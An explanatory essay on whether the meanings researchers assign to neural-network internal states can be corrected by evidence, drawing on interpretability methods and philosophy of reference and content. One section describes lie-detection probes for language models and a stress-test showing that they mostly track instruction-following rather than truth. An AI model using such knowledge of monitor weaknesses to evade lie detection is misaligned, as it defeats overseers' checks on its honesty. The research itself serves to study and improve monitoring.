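# Whether concepts in neural networks have meanings that can be empirically revised

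## What it means for a network's concept to be revisable

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights used in the arithmetic, so nobody decides in advance what each part of the finished network is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by examining the network's internals. They often describe their results in terms of meaning, reporting, for example, that one pattern of numbers stands for a position on a game board and another for the truth of a sentence.

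Statements about what part of a network means look like factual claims, which can turn out false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists concluded that it did not exist. Physicists kept the word "mass" but changed what they took it to mean. Whether experiments can similarly correct the meanings people assign to a network's internal parts is a question partly for interpretability and partly for the philosophy of language and mind. The phrase "revising the network's concept" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to changing what people say about an unchanged network or to a change in the network itself.

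### Internal states and how researchers read them

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An internal state is a pattern in these numbers. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In such a model, each layer's list for a single word often contains thousands of numbers, which change from word to word.

Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of thousands of numbers fixes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, which researchers call activation space. A direction in that space specifies how much of each number to include in a sum. The larger the sum for a given input, the more active the direction is. Researchers often prefer directions to single units (neurons) because one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to people (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding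 AI from the Inside*).

A feature is a proposed basic unit of the network's computation, usually a direction. Barez and colleagues require that, when researchers associate a feature with a concept, its activation predicts the presence of the concept and causally affects behaviour that involves the concept. They define "concept" loosely, as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they allow that a network may have concepts for which people have no word. An English label for a feature may therefore be only the nearest word.

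To find out whether activations carry a given property, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from them. They label texts as, say, about water or not, collect the network's activations on those texts, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or use another model to do this. Because finding a feature and naming it are separate steps, the name can be wrong even when the SAE has found the feature correctly.

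In an intervention, an experimenter changes a network's internal state and observes the effect on its output. Strengthening a direction might make a model bring up rivers in a conversation about tax, which would be some evidence that the direction is related to rivers, but would not rule out that other parts of the network are too. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures that also carry refusal may remain undiscovered.

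### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. The LessWrong essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. Some describe features as parts of the network, joined by weights, while others describe them as things in a picture, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. Both uses often occur in the same paper. To separate them, the essay borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical item that carries a meaning, and its content, which is what the vehicle is about. For example, the lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content.

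Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also recommend distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle, because this separates two lines of research. One is about which contents a model represents, for instance whether it has information about causes in the world or only about which words tend to occur together. The other is about which parts of the model carry those contents. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle.

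A representation can be correct or incorrect because it has content. A town map that shows a bridge in the wrong place is mistaken, but the same lines on wallpaper would be neither right nor wrong because they don't represent the town. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), follow the philosopher Harding in setting three conditions for activations to count as representations: they must carry information, the network must use it, and misrepresentation must be possible. Theories disagree about what gives a state one content rather than another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) looks to both what produces the state and what the system is set up to do with it.

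### State W

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is active when the model reads about water, and they name it state W. Real features are rarely this tidy.

W is a definite list of numbers that two laboratories with the same model could compare entry by entry, but they could still disagree about what it represents. It might stand for the substance H2O, for any clear drinkable liquid, or for the word "water". These go together in ordinary text, since people who write about the substance usually mean the liquid and usually use the word, so distinguishing them requires unusual passages. The table shows how W should behave on three such passages if it works correctly.

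| Passage | If W stands for H2O | If W stands for any clear drinkable liquid | If W stands for the word "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam turns a turbine (the word "water" does not occur) | active | inactive | inactive |
| A guest sips neat gin | inactive | active | inactive |
| A minister calls a scandal "water under the bridge" | inactive | inactive | active |

(Gin is more than half water by volume, so even the second row relies on an agreement about what the passage is about.)

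Now suppose W is active on the gin passage. Its content may be any clear drinkable liquid, in which case the activation is correct. Or its content may be H2O, in which case W misfired, much as a person might mistake a glass of gin for water. We can't determine which from this activation alone, because a surprising activation could be either evidence about the content or an error. More passages would help distinguish a lone misfire from a steady pattern, but we would still need a theory of content to distinguish a steady pattern of errors from a different meaning.

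### Three questions about W

A researcher's claim that an internal state W has a given content is an attribution. Correcting that claim is attribution revision, and it doesn't change the network's weights. For example, a laboratory might publish W as "the H2O direction", and later experimenters might find that it is inactive on steam but active on "water under the bridge". They would conclude that W stands for the word "water" rather than the substance.

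Even if the attribution is accurate, W itself may misdescribe the world or refer to nothing at all. The philosophical tool for this question is ontological commitment, which concerns what must exist for a theory, or a system's representations, to be correct. *On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) gave the notion its classic form, in which a theory is committed to whatever its "somethings" must range over for its statements to be true. Saying that there are prime numbers between 1000 and 1010 commits the speaker to numbers. Saying that some dogs are white commits the speaker to white dogs, but not to a further entity, whiteness. The test identifies only what a theory requires to exist, so anyone who says that there are centaurs is committed to centaurs even though there are none.

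Quine also separated meaning from naming. "Pegasus" is meaningful though it names nothing, so a state like W could have a definite content even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" name one planet but differ in meaning, so it took observation, not reflection on the words, to discover that they name the same thing. Similarly, "H2O" and "the stuff in rivers and taps" differ in meaning but pick out roughly the same substance. Two laboratories could therefore agree on which substance W refers to and still disagree about W's content.

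The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* restricts the notion to interpreted theories, because uninterpreted ones have no content. The direction W, as a bare list of numbers, is also uninterpreted, so we have to attribute a meaning to it before applying Quine's test. If W stands for the word "water", very little has to exist for it to be correct. If it stands for water as some ancient Greek philosophers conceived it, a basic element out of which other bodies are made, then either it refers to nothing or it refers to ordinary water and describes it badly. Even once interpreted, W resembles the predicate "is water" more than a sentence, and a predicate on its own is neither true nor false. A commitment would arise only where W combines with other states into something like the claim that there is water in the glass. Williams and colleagues list as an open question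 whether and how models build such propositions from parts.

Concept revision is a change in the concept that a person, a community or a network uses. Further training might leave the direction W in place but change which inputs activate it and how later layers use it, so that W comes to represent H2O instead of clear drinkable liquids. Researchers' earlier claim that W represented clear drinkable liquids would then have been correct when they made it but would now be out of date.

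Evidence about one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. Suppose W is inactive on gin in March but active on gin in June, after the model has had more training. The content attributed to W in March may have been wrong, W's content may have changed since then, or its content may be the same and the newer model may make more mistakes.

Sometimes the evidence fits several attributions. Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not decide between them, though further facts might. For example, a laboratory that has tested W only on ordinary text cannot tell whether W represents H2O or clear drinkable liquid, but testing it on a few passages about steam could settle the question. Indeterminacy means that no fact of any kind decides between the attributions. If W's content were indeterminate between H2O and clear drinkable liquid, a complete record of the network's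 training, its behaviour and every possible intervention would still fit both.

How we interpret these cases depends on what we take an attribution of content to be. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) discusses whether network representations are discoveries of genuine patterns or useful constructions. Representational realism is the view that internal states have contents independently of anyone's interpretation, so an attribution can be mistaken. Pragmatism about content is the view that researchers assign contents because doing so helps explain behaviour. Both views leave room for attribution revision. But if a laboratory's label for W served all of the laboratory's purposes, a realist can still hold that the label was wrong, while a pragmatist will find it hard to say what the mistake was.

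### What depends on a correct attribution

Little is at stake in the water example, but more is at stake in the monitors that researchers are building to detect when language models lie. A common definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. These monitors attribute that belief to a model based on its internal state, so they are only as good as that attribution.

Whether a statement is false and whether a model believes it are separate questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on true statements but not false ones, whoever produced them, and calls it a useful input for a lie detector. The feature would not by itself show what the model believes about its own statement. *Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and uses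 working conditions instead. Under one of these, a model counts as believing a statement if it is known to predict a training corpus well and could not do so without having taken the statement to be true. This is a reasonable way to label test cases, but it does not establish what a probe trained on them responds to.

The worry has experimental support. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and as fifteen characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a phlogiston chemist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as a plain assistant. They then placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, so that a probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. The score of one earlier probe,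 which reads the activations at the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues compared correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. When the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, they compared "(13)" with "[11]". Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on Llama, and the exception scored 0 on a different test. What people had labelled as truth or honesty was largely compliance with instructions. W has a smaller version of the same problem, because it involves a substance and a word that almost always occur together.

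Their own probe, whose training examples include instructions to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 on the shared role-play test. It also scored perfectly on the tests that separate truth from obedience and from two other properties that a probe might detect instead, though they acknowledge that they designed its training with these in mind. They expect to find more such confusions, and one result supports this. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of those tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. Something other than the three known properties caused this failure, and they have not yet identified it.

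## How the meanings of scientific terms were tested and revised

Scientists had trouble with properties that occur together long before they used probes to study neural networks. Near the surface of the earth, for example, an object with more mass also has more weight. While such properties go together, speakers have no reason to decide which of them a word stands for. When experiments later separate the properties, people have to decide what the word meant before. They may conclude that it stood for one of the properties and earlier speakers had false beliefs about that property, that it stood for nothing, or that it stood for both.

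### Why a definition does not protect a claim from evidence

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) rejected the division between analytic and synthetic claims, partly because of how tests work. Analytic claims, such as "bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean, while synthetic claims, such as "water boils at 100 °C", are about the world. On the view he rejected, experiments can correct beliefs but never meanings, so no experiment would bear on the claim about bachelors.

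Suppose a thermometer reads 97 °C in boiling water. The reading conflicts with the combined assumptions that water boils at 100 °C, that the sample is pure, that the air pressure is normal and that the thermometer is accurate. Giving up any one of them would remove the conflict. At an altitude of 900 metres, it should be the one about pressure. Quine claimed more generally that we can test statements about the world against experience "only as a corporate body". It follows that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others, and that no statement is immune to revision. Some people had even proposed dropping the logical law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. In practice we prefer changes that keep our theories simple and leave most of our beliefs alone, so we would sooner give up a belief about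 the houses on Elm Street than a law of logic.

Scientists can revise definitions in response to evidence. The word "atom" once meant something indivisible. When physicists found that atoms contain electrons and a nucleus, they dropped indivisibility from the definition rather than conclude that atoms don't exist.

This could have been a discovery about atoms or a new use for an old word. Quine's argument makes it harder to decide which, because he thought it was nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. (He later argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers say.) Other philosophers looked for the answer in the word's reference, which is what it picks out.

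### How "water" could keep its referent

In lectures published in 1972 as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the older view that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. That view implies that people with badly mistaken beliefs about water were talking about something else, or about nothing. In one of Kripke's examples, most people believe only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man named Schmidt really proved it. On the description view, these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". It seems clear, however, that they refer to Gödel and have a false belief about him. Kripke proposed that a name gets its referent when someone first gives it to a person, and that later speakers inherit the referent from the people they learnt the name from. He extended the idea to words for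 natural kinds, such as gold and tigers.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, made a similar argument about water. He argued that two common assumptions cannot both be true: that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about "water", but the word applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because what it applied to depended partly on the liquid around the speaker.

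Putnam also explained how a word introduced with a few samples comes to refer to a whole kind. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition rather than applying "water" to gin. Ordinary speakers defer to chemists about what counts as the same liquid, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. When eighteenth-century chemists concluded that water is a compound and not an element, they were therefore correcting a belief about the same substance that earlier speakers had meant by "water".

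This account has a gap, because pointing at the sample in the glass does not settle which kind the word names. The sample is H2O, but it is also a liquid, a drink and something that contains hydrogen. The speakers' intentions or descriptions must also help determine the kind. In *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, Brigandt (2005) uses the biological term "homology", which covers structures such as the human arm and the bat's wing, to argue that the causal theory is incomplete even for natural kinds.

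### Newton's "mass" and two quantities

Sometimes a term could refer to either of two things, and nothing in how it is used determines which. Hartry Field described such a case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973).

In special relativity, a body's rest mass is the mass that an observer moving with it would measure. Its relativistic mass is the rest mass multiplied by the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg that passes a laboratory at 0.6c has a Lorentz factor of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25, so its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. Its momentum is rest mass times Lorentz factor times velocity, or 0.75 kg times c.

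Newtonian physicists held both of the claims in the table. (A frame is the point of view of an observer in steady motion.)

| Newtonian claim | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False: 1 kg × 0.6c gives 0.6 kg times c | True: 1.25 kg × 0.6c gives 0.75 kg times c |
| Mass is the same in every frame | True: 1 kg in every frame | False: 1.25 kg in the laboratory, 1 kg for an observer travelling with the body |

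No quantity satisfies both claims. Newton's contemporaries could not have noticed the difference, because the two masses of a one-kilogram body differ by only about five millionths of a gram even at about 30 kilometres a second, the speed at which the earth orbits the sun.

Field concluded that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity, but was "partially referring" to both, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, a sentence using the word is true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both. "The cannonball has more mass than the musket ball", said of two objects at rest in a laboratory, is true. Each claim in the table is neither true nor false, because it is true on only one reading. But the two claims joined by "and" are false on both readings. We can therefore say that Newtonian mechanics as a whole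 was false without denying that Newtonians said some true things about mass.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* adds an earlier stage. Before Newton, physicists did not distinguish mass from weight, so "heavier than" could mean having more of either. A 3 kg rock on the moon has more mass than a 1 kg rock on earth but weighs only about half as much. Field argues that, in the pre-Newtonian sense of the word, there was no fact about which rock was heavier. Because this is indeterminacy and not underdetermination, better records of how people talked before Newton would not settle the question. Experiments revealed the indeterminacy, but physicists removed it by using separate words.

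Papineau argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) that scientific definitions are normally imprecise, because nothing settles which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. He thinks this is usually harmless, and that scientists have to refine a term only when the imprecision leaves open what the term refers to.

Some philosophers, including John Earman and Arthur Fine in *Against indeterminacy* (1977), reject Field's reading of "mass". Physicists now mostly use the word for rest mass, and we can even keep Newton's formula for momentum with rest mass if we reinterpret "velocity" as the distance the body covers in the laboratory divided by the time on a clock that travels with it. The velocity is then 0.75c instead of 0.6c, and 1 kg × 0.75c is the right momentum. But we now have to choose a meaning for "velocity" instead of "mass", as Quine's picture would lead us to expect.

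### Phlogiston and "dephlogisticated air"

According to the phlogiston theory, burning materials release phlogiston into the air, and a candle in a sealed jar goes out when the air can hold no more. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. The gas was oxygen, but Priestley concluded that it was air with the phlogiston removed and named it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier later explained burning as combination with oxygen, which made phlogiston unnecessary to the explanation.

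Phlogiston does not exist, so the word "phlogiston" referred to nothing, but it is harder to say what Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to. If his description fixed the referent, the term also referred to nothing, and his reports of how candles burned in it were not true. If the gas in his vessel fixed it, he was always talking about oxygen, even when he was only drawing out the consequences of his theory. Philip Kitcher's *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) therefore assigns a referent to each use separately. Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas he had collected, and to nothing when he meant whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher called the set of all the ways a community fixes a term's referent the term's reference potential, and he treated conceptual change as change in this set. In this case, chemists stopped using the description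 to fix the referent but still used the gas. Kitcher's *Genes* (1982) applies the same approach to biology and describes scientists as coming to understand better what they had been talking about.

It is hard to separate the uses of a term that depend on the substance from those that depend on the theory. Priestley said that candles burn well in dephlogisticated air because it has room for phlogiston, and that single use of the term depended on both the gas and the phlogiston theory. If we sort his uses by asking which reading makes him right, we risk attributing our own chemistry to him.

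Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* presents the standard complaint against causal theories of reference, that they make reference too easy. If "phlogiston" had simply referred to whatever is responsible for burning, with no further description, it might have referred to oxygen, and nobody could have discovered that phlogiston does not exist. Description theories, on the other hand, cannot explain how a term keeps its referent when the theory changes. Hao proposes a theory that combines the two.

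No single experiment defeated phlogiston. As Hasok Chang recounts in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher granted that Lavoisier's theory had no clear advantage at first in fitting the evidence, but argued that the phlogiston theories failed on new evidence from the 1780s.

### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people learned to measure temperature, which, unlike Priestley's gas, can't be collected in a jar. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this seems to require already knowing the true temperatures, which we would need a thermometer to measure.

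A thermometer's readings depend on the fluid inside it. If we fill a thermometer with water and space the marks evenly between freezing and boiling, it will show less than 30 when a mercury thermometer shows 50. As it warms from freezing, its reading will first fall below zero, because water contracts until about 4 °C. People could reject water by using their senses, since a water thermometer puts some temperatures in the wrong order. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers all get the order right but still disagree with one another between the fixed points.

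In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault reasoned that, whatever temperature is, thermometers of a single type should give the same reading in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, where they differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he varied the amount of air inside. He could make this comparison without a theory of heat or any known temperature. The test eliminated mercury as a rival to air, but it did not prove that air expands evenly, because instruments can agree and all be wrong.

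Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they cannot justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. They now trust the thermometer over their own sensation when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in iced water.

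### Kuhn's objection

All these accounts assume that earlier and later scientists were, at least partly, talking about the same things. The historian Thomas Kuhn denied this for the largest changes in science. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) collects the main passages. At low speeds, Einstein's equations reduce to ones that look like Newton's, but Kuhn argued that the symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy, so in his view the derived equations are not Newton's theory. He also said that the people who thought Copernicus mad for claiming that the earth moved were "not either just wrong or quite wrong", because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth". Paul Feyerabend argued similarly about temperature. In classical thermodynamics, heat never passes by itself from a cold body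 to a hot one. In the later theory of moving molecules, such a flow is only overwhelmingly unlikely, so he concluded that the two theories contain different concepts of temperature.

If Kuhn was right, a change of theory replaces one subject with another rather than correcting what a term means. On the usual reading, which McDowell (2025) describes, Kuhn thought that a theoretical term gets its whole meaning from its definition and its connections to other terms. Some philosophers even define theoretical terms this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the example of "force". On this approach, the term's meaning comes from Newton's laws and from laws about particular forces, so every change in those laws would change the meaning.

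Kuhn also drew on his work as a historian, reporting in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that old scientific texts regularly contain passages that make no sense to a modern reader. He did not think we should dismiss these passages as mistakes. He also used this point against Putnam's example of water. "H2O" covers ice and steam, but chemists in 1750 considered being liquid essential to water, so it isn't obvious that their word applied to everything that is H2O.

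Causal theorists reply that theories can contradict each other without sharing meanings. As Raatikainen describes the proposal, theories can be compared if their terms refer to the same things, even if the meanings change. Copernicus and his critics disagreed about the same planet, even if they meant different things by "earth".

That reply works only where a term's reference stays the same, which Norton argues is more likely when few other candidates are close to its referent. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, people can have many false beliefs about a city and still refer to it, since no other city fits better. In mathematics, however, a small change in the description of a function gives a different function. By this test, Kuhn's argument is weak for "earth", which has no close rival. It is stronger for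 "mass", which has one, although even there the old term had a partial connection to both modern quantities. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* similarly concludes that the reference of words like "water" can change, but that Kuhn's side has not conclusively shown that changes of theory change it.

Kuhn rejected the relativist reading of his work. *Meta-Incommensurability* points out that theories that differ in meaning can still be compared, since one may plainly predict better than another where the phenomena are clearly defined.

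### Conditions for revision

Four conditions recur in these cases. If any one of them fails, it is hard to see how evidence could correct a claim about what a term stands for. Even when all four hold, there may be no single answer to what the term stands for. "Mass" met all four, but if Field is right, no fact settled which quantity it had stood for.

1. People use the term on many occasions and in varied circumstances. Putnam's speaker can withdraw a definition given over a glass of gin because there are plenty of other samples to go by. Variety matters more than number, as no amount of weighing at the earth's surface would have separated mass from weight.

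2. The term has links to other claims. "Mass" appeared both in a claim about momentum and in a claim about frames, and the trouble came to light because no quantity satisfied both. Evidence would have had nothing to conflict with if the word had been a bare label.

3. Investigators have access to the referent that does not depend on the claim they are testing. Lavoisier could study Priestley's gas without believing in phlogiston, and Regnault could compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. The access may be limited. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests judging a physical term by whether we can specify its referent within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate.

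4. Users accept correction. Ordinary speakers let chemists tell them whether a glass holds water. If they did not, the chemists' results would still be true of H2O, but everyone else's word might simply mean any clear drinkable liquid, and the results would not show that anyone had misapplied it.

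## What could fix the meaning of an internal state

Putnam's speaker can withdraw the word "water" on learning that the glass holds gin, but nobody uses state W in this way. Nobody introduced W with a sample, and the network does not defer to chemists about when to activate it. If W has content, something else must determine it.

Philosophers of mind have several theories of how an internal state could get its meaning, most of them developed to explain how states of an animal's brain can be about things. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, such a theory has to start from relations that don't already involve meaning, or it would be circular. The theories start from different relations, so they disagree about what W means and about what evidence would show that a laboratory had labelled it wrongly.

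### Covariation and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory of content, the covariation theory, holds that an internal state means whatever reliably activates it, much as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Suppose an internal state W is active on passages about rivers and taps, inactive on "water under the bridge", and active whenever a character drinks gin. On this theory, W means "water or gin" rather than "water", so its activations on gin are all correct.

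The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. In his example, a person sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If the thought means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person has made no mistake. We can redescribe any error this way as the correct use of a wider concept. The theory makes labels easy to test, because anything that reliably activates the state but doesn't fit the label refutes the label, but it also implies that the state itself can never be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that information alone cannot be enough for content.

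A state need not mean whatever activates it most often, so we can't treat W's activations on gin as errors just because they are rare. A smoke alarm still signals fire even if it goes off for burnt toast nineteen times for every real fire. Counting only activations in good conditions, such as daylight in the case of the horse, doesn't help much either, unless we can say which conditions are good without already knowing what the state means.

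Fodor's own solution is that the mistaken link depends on the correct one. If horses stopped causing "horse" thoughts, cows would stop causing them too, but horses would go on causing them even if nobody ever mistook a cow for a horse. With people this is a thought experiment, but researchers could try it on a network by training one copy until water no longer activates W, and another until gin no longer does. If gin also stops activating W in the first copy, while water still activates it in the second, then W means water and the activations on gin are mistakes. If each link survives the loss of the other, W covers both liquids. The result might be hard to interpret, because retraining also changes other things in the model, and Fodor's test is about what would happen if as little as possible changed.

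### What a state is for

A smoke alarm signals fire even when toast sets it off, because its job is to detect fire. Teleosemantics applies this idea to things that nobody designed. A heart always makes a noise as it pumps blood, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that content depends on functions like this one. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that a state can also acquire a function through learning within one animal's life. The state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and indicating that thing becomes its function. A state with such a function can misrepresent, much as a heart can fail to pump.

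A state's function can still leave its content open. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above them can make them swim up to their deaths. In that case the internal magnet is wrong if it stands for the direction of oxygen-free water, but accurate if it stands for the direction of the local magnetic field. Millikan chose oxygen-free water, because that is what the state has to match for the bacteria to survive. Dretske doubted that anything in so simple an organism settles which of these the magnet stands for.

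Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a more general account, which the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) applies to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In Shea's account, a state's content depends on the system's task and on a relation between its internal states and the world. The task is to produce outcomes that the system tends to produce now because producing them in the past helped preserve that tendency, through natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. A frog, for example, snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because these were usually flies, so the frog's task is to catch flies (or food), and it fails when it catches something else that is small, black and flying. The relation, which may be a correlation, is one that the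 system uses to perform its task. A state's content is the condition whose relation to the state explains the system's success.

On this account, a laboratory could test the label "water" by measuring how W affects predictions, because training changes a language model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. Suppose W improves predictions on passages about rivers and taps but makes them slightly worse on passages about gin. Training would then have kept W because it tracks water, despite its response to gin, so the activations on gin are errors. If W helps equally with gin, perhaps because people pour, sip and spill both liquids, the label was too narrow. The relevant measurements are those from training, when the weights were changing, and laboratories may not have kept them.

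Critics object to making meaning depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk and act as he did, but on a theory like Millikan's, its states would mean nothing because they would have no history of selection or learning.

### Meaning from connections to other concepts

On a conceptual role theory, a state's meaning comes mainly from its connections to other states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, using the example of a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, too small to see, or puffs of scent used by intelligent ants. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, but we can recognise each as a stamp because we know that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi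 and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

They argue that a network can learn such roles from text because human concepts helped to produce the text. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has never been shown a zinc ion, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one would be.

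If this theory is right, W means water only if its connections resemble those of our concept of water. Strengthening W should make the model more likely to produce text about rain, ice and thirst. If strengthening W leads only to text about glasses, pouring and sipping, then W is closer to the concept of a drink, and the label "water" was wrong.

Piantadosi and Hill use the discovery that water is H2O to argue that meaning grows by degrees. The word "water" already had a role before anyone knew what water was made of, and the discovery connected it to "hydrogen" and "oxygen". They add that people also revised what the word referred to. On Putnam's account, the word had referred to H2O all along, and only people's beliefs changed. If further training connects W to states for hydrogen and oxygen, this is concept revision on the conceptual role theory, but on a causal theory like Putnam's, the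 network may only have learned more about something W already represented.

The theory makes it difficult to say when two networks share a concept, since no two will have exactly the same connections. Requiring similar roles instead of identical ones helps, but then someone has to decide how similar is enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière also object that indefinitely many systems of concepts are internally coherent, so something outside the system must explain why one of them fits our world. People on Twin Earth, for instance, connect "water" to rain, ice and thirst exactly as we do, but they are talking about XYZ.

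### Maps in activation space

A dot on a map stands for a town partly because its distances from the other dots match the town's distances from the other towns. Structural correspondence theories hold that some internal states represent in the same way. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path before it moves.

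Language models contain similar patterns. As Williams recounts, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard chart of how similar the colours look to people. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned only from text. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations along which events fall roughly in date order. By analogy, W might mean water because its distances from the states for ice, steam and gin match relations between the substances.

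But such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain states would still not be about asteroids. Williams, following Shea, therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which takes two things.

Later processing must respond to the relation between the states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found some evidence of this in language models asked for the capital of Poland. The models moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. When the researchers added the same list where a model would otherwise have produced "China", the answer could change to "Beijing". This had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the list is at best part of how the models find capitals.

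The network's success must also depend on how closely its states match the structure in question. This is harder to establish, because the statistics of language have a structure similar to the world's. Words for similar colours tend to occur in similar sentences, so the activations might match the colours only because they match the words. W raises the same problem, because "water" and "ice" appear in many of the same sentences and also refer to things with the same chemical formula.

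Williams suggests looking for cases where the two structures differ. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. An experimenter could adjust a layer's activations to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then to fit the word statistics instead, and compare the effects on performance. Chen and colleagues (2023) tried something close to the first adjustment. They pushed the activations for a city's name towards or away from values that fit its true latitude and longitude, then tested whether the model could name the city's country. Pushing them away clearly hurt performance, while pushing them closer helped only a little. This shows that the geographical pattern matters, but not that it matters more than the word statistics, because they did not try the second adjustment.

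### Interpreting the whole system

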